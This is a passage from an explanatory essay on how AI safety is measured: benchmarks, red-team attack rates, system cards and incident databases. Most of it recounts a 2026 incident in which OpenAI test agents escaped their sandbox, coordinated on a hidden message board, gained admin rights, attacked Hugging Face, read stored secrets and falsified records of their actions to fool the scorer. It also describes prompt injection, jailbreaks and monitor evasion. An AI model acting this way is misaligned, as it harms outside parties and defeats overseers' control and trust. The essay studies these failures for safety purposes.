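The number of working days lost or restricted because of injury was a better predictor of fatal accidents. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year were 2.7 times as likely to have a fatal accident the following year as mines with none, again after adjusting for hours. A measure that accounts for severity can therefore help predict fatal accidents even when a simple count of injuries does not.

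The near misses in these records were serious events. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) explains that mines must report events such as unplanned roof falls, explosions, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses and caused 9% of the deaths. By contrast, handling materials caused about a third of the injuries that led to lost working days but was not among the ten leading causes of death.

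Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of the deaths but less than 1% of the reported near misses. The study is also mostly about ordinary fatal accidents, since 87% of the accidents killed one person. The researchers counted the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, as a single fatal event.

The same condition applies to AI. If a bank's AI agent gives fewer rude answers, the bank has learned almost nothing about the risk that someone will trick the agent into making a payment. The bank would learn much more by counting the emails that led the agent to start a payment that another check then stopped.

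### Failure records in industry and in AI

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their processes, while "frontier AI labs have benchmarks". MIRI wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than humans, and the engineer shares that aim.

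Industry also has too few disasters to measure its largest risks directly. The engineer roughly estimates that well-run oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single source of risk will kill someone. By the rule of three, a company would need 30,000 years of operation without such a death to show from its record alone that the risk is this low. Engineers instead collect failure data on parts that exist in large numbers, such as valves and pumps, and use a causal model to work out which combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The result depends on the accuracy of the model, and an engineer who overlooks a cause shared by several failures will underestimate the risk.

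A popular AI model handles more requests in a day than a refinery valve does in its lifetime, so its developer can measure common failures very precisely. But a new model may replace it within months, and the old failure rate may no longer apply. Developers also lack well-tested causal models that connect the rate of bad answers to the risk of disaster.

The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which people notice during normal operation, from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Safeguards against rare emergencies are especially likely to have hidden failures, and a count of breakdowns will not include these failures.

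Some AI tests place a model in a simulated situation where it would benefit from deceiving its developers. The engineer warns that training a model to pass these tests may teach it to detect them or to deceive more skilfully. In either case, recorded failures would fall, and the developers could not tell from the count whether the model had become more honest. The engineer infers this from how training works and offers no data on how often it happens.

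### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to learn more from a small test than the rule of three allows. A language model's answers are partly random, so a request it refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the "elicitation probability". They can estimate it by sending the same request many times. For one particular harmful sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

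They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. If p(n) is the level that only one request in n reaches, they assume that for large n:

−log p(n) = C ÷ n^k

C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing a harmful answer, and that the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The testers could expect serious trouble from wider use even if they had seen no harmful answers.

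Risk can also build up even if no single request is especially dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution of scores forecast too low 72% of the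 time.

They also ran a smaller experiment, closer to real use, in which they checked the model's actual answers for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the most dangerous request would succeed on more than half of attempts. In another experiment, they gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, though a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

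The researchers checked forecasts only for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a million-fold from a curve fitted to ten points. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test requests from past use, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. An untested kind of request could therefore undermine the forecast, just as it undermines the rule of three.

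The method also requires testers to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. A bank could use it to estimate how often its agent would obey a malicious email, but only if someone thought to test for that. The forecast would be the same whether the agent's account could approve payments or only read messages.

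## What do AI benchmarks, red teams and incident lists count?

Most published figures on AI safety start with a person or another AI model judging whether an answer or action was acceptable. The figure also depends on which cases the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and how they combined the judgments. The same model can get very different scores depending on these choices.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

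AIR 2024 is a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Yu and colleagues used it as a case study and praised how well it documents the risks it covers. Its designers sorted the risks in eight government regulations and 16 company policies into categories, then compared these categories with three earlier benchmarks. The most comprehensive of these benchmarks covered only 71% of the regulatory risks, with gaps such as automated decision-making. A language model wrote most of the test requests for AIR 2024, and people reviewed them.

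The model under test answers each request in a single exchange. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then scores the answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response or 0 for harmful compliance. The designers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human reviewers and found good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The main measure is the refusal rate, the share of answers that scored 1.

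Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, answers 12 ambiguously and complies with eight. Its refusal rate is 80%. A benchmark that counted only full compliance as failure would score the same answers at 92%. Neither score depends on how dangerous the eight harmful answers were, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes "Production Benchmarks" that represent difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that comply with the company's safety policies. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

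Choosing items this way can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, independently of each other. If testers collect only requests that the older model failed, the older model will score close to zero and the newer one about 95%, although the two are equally safe. The same problem affects OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Attacker programs wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects those models to score lower.

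The ranking of two models can depend on the scoring formula. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, tends to reward long responses because they have more chances to include something the graders want, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. GPT-5.5 beats the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before this adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5 after it.

An accurate score can fail to support the conclusion people draw from it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares AI evaluations to laboratory experiments, which measure something specific under specific conditions. For example, a model that spots errors inserted into published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a novice whose own experiment has failed. Batalis doesn't consider this a flaw in the test, since no single experiment has to answer every question.

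### How a red team produces an attack success rate

OpenAI's card also reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, as in the malicious email to the bank's agent. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 "arenas" against agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools. The attacks try to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments.

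For each scenario, the testers estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed, then averaged the results. The attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra was tested with its safeguards enabled but does not say this about Sol, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

The 8.5% figure is consistent with different success rates for a single attempt. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, each attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. If the attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the others, a single attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which helps readers tell these cases apart.

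The number of attempts and the judge's errors can both change how many goals a red team counts as achieved. Suppose a red team tests each model on 100 harmful goals and counts a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. Against model A, every attempt at every goal has a 5% chance of success. Against model B, attempts at five of the goals always succeed, and attempts at the other 95 never do. The last column shows the results for model B when the judge has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each safe answer for a harmful one.

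| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B | Model B with an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 43% |

The two models look equally safe after one attempt, but model A looks far worse after 50, which matters if real attackers can keep trying. The judge's errors also accumulate, so most of the successful attacks it reports for model B after 50 attempts are false alarms.

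### When attack success rates can be compared

Published comparisons of attack methods sometimes allow one method more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two ways of attacking Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival. The new method generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival generated only one answer per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

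Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiments with the new method, which changes the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, so the high rate came mainly from combining random answers with many tries. In another experiment, they sent 160 requests from an earlier study to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any special attack. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

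Some of those 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Yet the earlier study had treated high success rates in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's own rules.

Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is:

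reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, it flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Judge errors can differ between models in practice. One research team found that its judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

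Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. They liken violating this condition to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, requires that the requests and the judge accurately measure what the testers say they measure. Collecting more data does not fix a comparison that fails either condition.

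These conditions apply only when people compare rates. A red team can also look for a single attack that works, which proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took. A bank may learn more from one email that makes the agent start a payment than from a precise success rate, because staff can trace how the email got through.

### What two recent safety reports contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, 19 days after OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The table sorts some of the main findings in the two cards by type of evidence.

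| Kind of evidence | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of model behaviour | Worked around a warning or barrier in 19% of test runs, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 in single exchanges |
| Qualitative reading and judgement | Sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval | Has weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce experts in weapons work |
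| Tests of the surrounding system | Can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage | Has cyber safeguards about as robust as those on an earlier Fable model |
| Statements about company processes | Must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use | Has a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms |

OpenAI's card opens with seven main points. Four rest mainly on counts of model behaviour, two mainly describe protections OpenAI has added, and one concerns the model's ability to evade monitoring. None rests mainly on a qualitative reading of transcripts. In Anthropic's summary, the findings on misuse and agents are also mostly rates and comparisons with earlier models, but the conclusions about weapons and catastrophic risk depend more on judgement.

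Both companies ran many of these tests on the model without the protections customers normally get. OpenAI says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets its standards. This is a reasonable way to test one layer of protection, and a good score does not depend on a filter that might fail. But it cannot find faults in the protections the testers left out.

Much can depend on those protections. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model alone would give the same result for both, although they differ in what they will do and who can use them.

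One set of results in OpenAI's card shows how much a safeguard changed models' behaviour. Testers gave models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In this test it made little difference to Astra, whose rate was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rates don't account for the permissions that a particular bank has given its agent.

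OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A program that judged the model's written reasoning flagged about 53% fewer serious problems for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the remaining problems, Astra gave automated processes broader permissions than their tasks required. Each of these adds one flag to the total, but the permissions may stay in place after the task ends and create an architectural weakness. An engineer is more likely to notice that weakness by reading the transcripts than by seeing only the total.

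The card's section on internal deployment describes encryption, stricter isolation, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It gives no figures for how often these measures fail or how quickly staff respond. Readers therefore know much more about how often Astra misbehaves in tests than about how well the company would catch such behavior.

### Surveys of what evaluations cover

Two system cards cannot represent the whole field. In one of the first broad surveys, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, divided evaluations into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions, the economy and the environment. They found that most existing tests belonged to the first layer. Agents were still rare then, so the survey is better evidence about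 how the field began than about tests today.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found a similar focus on known risks. Only 40 went beyond those risks. Of these, 33 searched for new examples of a familiar kind of problem, five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but that safety tests usually omitted, and two looked for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between minor and serious harm, and just 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. Only 72 included an explicit statement of which risks they covered. Users of the others might assume that a good score covers risks the designers never considered.

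*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) exam 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by independent researchers. It scores the level of detail on each of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The scores range from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64.

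Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They included developers' reports whether or not these discussed a topic, but found independent studies by searching for evaluations of that topic. An independent study was therefore unlikely to score 0. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

The gaps in developers' reporting still matter because outsiders cannot fill all of them. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation, and independent researchers reported almost nothing about it either. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had shown they could report them. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said companies often run these evaluations only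 if they help to sell a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

This survey concerns harms to society more than faults in how an AI system or company works. But as with labour conditions, outsiders mostly learn about permissions, staffing and the handling of warnings only if the company tells them.

### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Red teaming began as a way to test plans and organisations. The Prussian army adopted a war game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cybersecurity red teams may try to enter a building or trick an employee into giving up a password, and see whether the defenders notice. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI companies have reduced this practice to a search for flaws in models.

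They propose red teaming at two levels. "Micro-level" red teaming attacks the model, as companies do now. "Macro-level" red teaming examines the whole project in seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the first stage, the team asks whether the problem needs AI. During design, it looks at how the parts might interact and whether the planned oversight would work. The team includes lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will operate. It also examines the organisation's incentives.

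This kind of exercise could find the weakness at the bank before anyone wrote a malicious email. A reviewer at the design stage would ask why an agent that reads email needs an account that can approve payments. A reviewer looking at incentives might ask whether the team that receives security reports loses its bonus if the launch is late.

Majumdar and colleagues support their criticism with earlier research and experience from cybersecurity, and they did not survey what companies do internally. Their description also fits some current tests less well than others, since Gray Swan's attacks and OpenAI's workplace tasks give the model tools and realistic surroundings. But the testers still design those surroundings and record what the model does in them, so they do not examine how a company chose its own permissions or who responds to an alert.

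The official US definition of AI red teaming was broader than much of the term's current use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that defined it as a structured search for flaws in an AI "system", including unforeseen behaviour. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that the term increasingly means provoking a model into bad responses. It adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, who often hear that a new product has been through it. They will be more reassured than they should be if they think the red team tested the whole organisation when it attacked only the model.

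Developers can reply that they already do more than count failures. In an alignment audit, for instance, researchers explore a model's behaviour in many open-ended situations and read the transcripts for signs of deception or unwanted goals. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue from several kinds of evidence that the danger is low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, assesses the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) through eight claims. The first four concern the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and the eighth is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering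 a misaligned model is low. The report also describes monitoring, code review and the isolation of models during training, and lists reasons its conclusions might be wrong.

This comes much closer to examining the whole system than a refusal rate does, and it disproves any claim that leading developers only count failures. Its reliability depends heavily on the seventh claim. An assessment can be right about every danger it covers and still miss the most important one, as the bank's would if the bank overlooked the shared account.

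A written argument also needs good evidence for each of its claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes how much one test shows from whether several kinds of evidence together justify releasing a model. A risk report addresses the second question, but any mistakes about what a single test shows carry over into the report.

Developers acknowledge some of these limits. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". This is modest evidence against the claim that good scores lead developers to overlook the limits of their tests.

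### What incident databases record

Benchmarks and red teams count failures that testers provoke, while incident databases count events from actual use. The best-known public one, the AI Incident Database, is a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative and covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did so. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. An entry typically gives a date, a short description, the organisations that allegedly built and used the system, and the people harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage.

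An event enters these databases only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. A user who gets an offensive answer from a chatbot can easily post a screenshot. If an agent copies a file to the wrong place, the error may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers it has little reason to announce it unless the law or its own policy requires disclosure. Journalists are also more likely to cover well-known companies and events in countries where they already work.

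The number of reports can therefore move in the opposite direction from the number of events. Suppose 200 harmful events happen in one year and 10% become public, so the database gains 20 incidents. The next year 150 events happen, but journalists have become more interested and 20% become public. The database gains 30 incidents, 50% more than the year before, although the number of events fell by 25%. Growing use of AI can also produce more incidents even if each use has become safer. Calculating the rate of incidents per use would require the number of uses, which companies rarely publish in enough detail.

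Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will appear in more incidents than one that does not look. If customers or officials treated the count as a ranking, they would punish the company that published its incidents and give others a reason not to publish their own. Even a firm's private records can omit the events that matter most, as BP's did with some of the earlier releases at Texas City.

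User reports also influence what goes into benchmarks. OpenAI tests its models' accuracy on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. This brings real failures into the test, but only those that users recognised. A confident mistake about an obscure medicine may never reach the test because the patient did not know it was wrong.

An incident report can still reveal more than the number of incidents does. It may describe what the system had access to, which warnings people ignored and how long the problem lasted, and a reader can look for the same pattern elsewhere. These details usually come from a company's own investigation or an outside inquiry, and seldom appear in news articles.

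## What warnings came before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what the agents did and what staff noticed. Staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the intrusion, beginning in late May, but none of these signs came from the test's score.

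### What the test counted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. To prove it succeeded, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data from the target system. OpenAI runs such tests to assess a model's capabilities and decide which safeguards it needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents.

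The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI's companion statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected one.

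An agent that submitted its flag and stopped would therefore have received the same score as one that went on to attack another company. Cheating could even have raised a model's score from 78% to 100%, if it solved every task except those 198 and then cheated to get the remaining flags. The score was not designed to show whether agents stayed inside the sandbox, and it could not reflect which services they could reach or how staff handled alerts.

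### From the first misuse to the intrusion

The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they sometimes needed to install software packages. OpenAI let them do this through a shared internal service, which could reach the internet. Many of the company's research workloads used the same credential to log in to the service.

The first known misuse was on 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the service gradually became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet.

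Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what it did next.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, but responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July.

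The agents' activity became so heavy that the service failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By then two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board the same day.

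Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI received an alert about its own network at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the incident on 20 July, while following up the alert, and disclosed its part the next day.

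### Earlier warnings from employees

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to emails seen by reporters for The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

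Unlike the others, this warning described a weakness in the company's safeguards. Employees could tell that nobody was watching the agents closely enough, even if they had not seen one misbehave.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff complained about security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees came away thinking that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Because these complaints were partly about outsiders, such as foreign governments, obtaining the company's secrets, they are weaker evidence about agent containment than the emails are. They do suggest that staff had trouble getting managers to act on security more generally.

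### Weak points in the set-up and the organisation

The shared service was an architectural weakness because OpenAI relied on it to keep the agents away from both the internet and one another. When agents learned to misuse it, both kinds of separation failed, making this a common-cause failure.

The shared credential was another architectural weakness, since it gave many separate workloads the same access. But after it was removed, agents found another way to misuse the service. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents escaped by combining several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the service knew about.

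OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

The organisational weaknesses were in how OpenAI shared information and assigned authority to act. The team that saw the message board in May had information that the leaders handling the July outage lacked. On 27 June, on-call staff decided whether to stop the run without knowing all the relevant facts. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a tool to find and halt every run of a particular test.

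OpenAI could have counted some of the warning signs. In a later review of one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Counting the serious cases separately at the time would have shown the problem growing.

The review also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around restrictions. However, OpenAI made these measurements after the incident, with monitors its staff had improved to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the same trends may not have been visible in June.

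### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in three visits to the company's offices, totalling six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI.

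The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and the causes of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

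The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May. They included the 27 June decision to let the run continue, but none of the seven questions covered that decision, and almost all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

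The volume of material also limited the investigation. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a copy of the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not read it all themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

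They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The agents' failures were far from independent, so the rule of three would have given a misleading limit on the risk. Testing one agent at a time could have produced few serious failures and still revealed little about what hundreds would do once they found one another.

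Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then treated another agent's message as permission and continued. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents created false records of their own actions. The investigators found only small experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Where agents explained their reasons, the aim was to fool the scoring program, and the investigators saw no case of an agent tampering with its transcript to fool a person. This is still a problem for evaluators, who usually count failures by reading such records.

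In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the new details scary and the investigation's limits "terrifying". These limits matter most for the organisational questions. The investigators explain the agents' reasoning in detail but had no mandate to examine the reasoning of the staff who let the tests continue.

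### A failure of alignment, security or response?

One reading is that OpenAI trained the models badly. During training, some agents received rewards after getting forbidden access to an answer, which would have encouraged them to try again. The agents that refused to join the attack had access to the same message board, so access alone does not explain why the others joined.

But the set-up around a model had a large effect on its behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised computer systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate by more than 99%. This supports the critics' view that a model's safety depends on the system around it, and counts against treating the incident as purely a fault in the model.

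The experiments are part of OpenAI's case that its normal safeguards would have worked. The company also has an "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI ran this system on some of the records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

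These results make it plausible that the missing safeguards were an important cause, but they are OpenAI's findings about its own safeguards. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitors may be less effective against a new kind of misconduct. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers if it had applied evenly to them. A few agents could still do serious damage, since a single agent can discover a flaw and pass it on.

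An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Two weeks before the intrusion, staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. Better training might have made agents less likely to try to escape, and better isolation might have stopped them, but neither would explain why OpenAI was still running the test on 11 July.

Incident response is therefore a necessary part of the explanation, and OpenAI accepts this. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The companion statement, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could" and describes weak escalation as a contributing cause.

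OpenAI has published much less about its staff's decisions than about its agents' actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The companion statement quotes the models at length but does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing these processes. In November two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach to security.

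An official inquiry might supply some of the missing information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### How similar was this to Texas City?

Some of the precursors resemble those at Texas City, where the tower had overfilled during most earlier start-ups without causing an accident. In both cases, staff saw signs that a safeguard was failing, but work continued. Both organisations were also under schedule pressure, and both restarted work after an incomplete repair or review.

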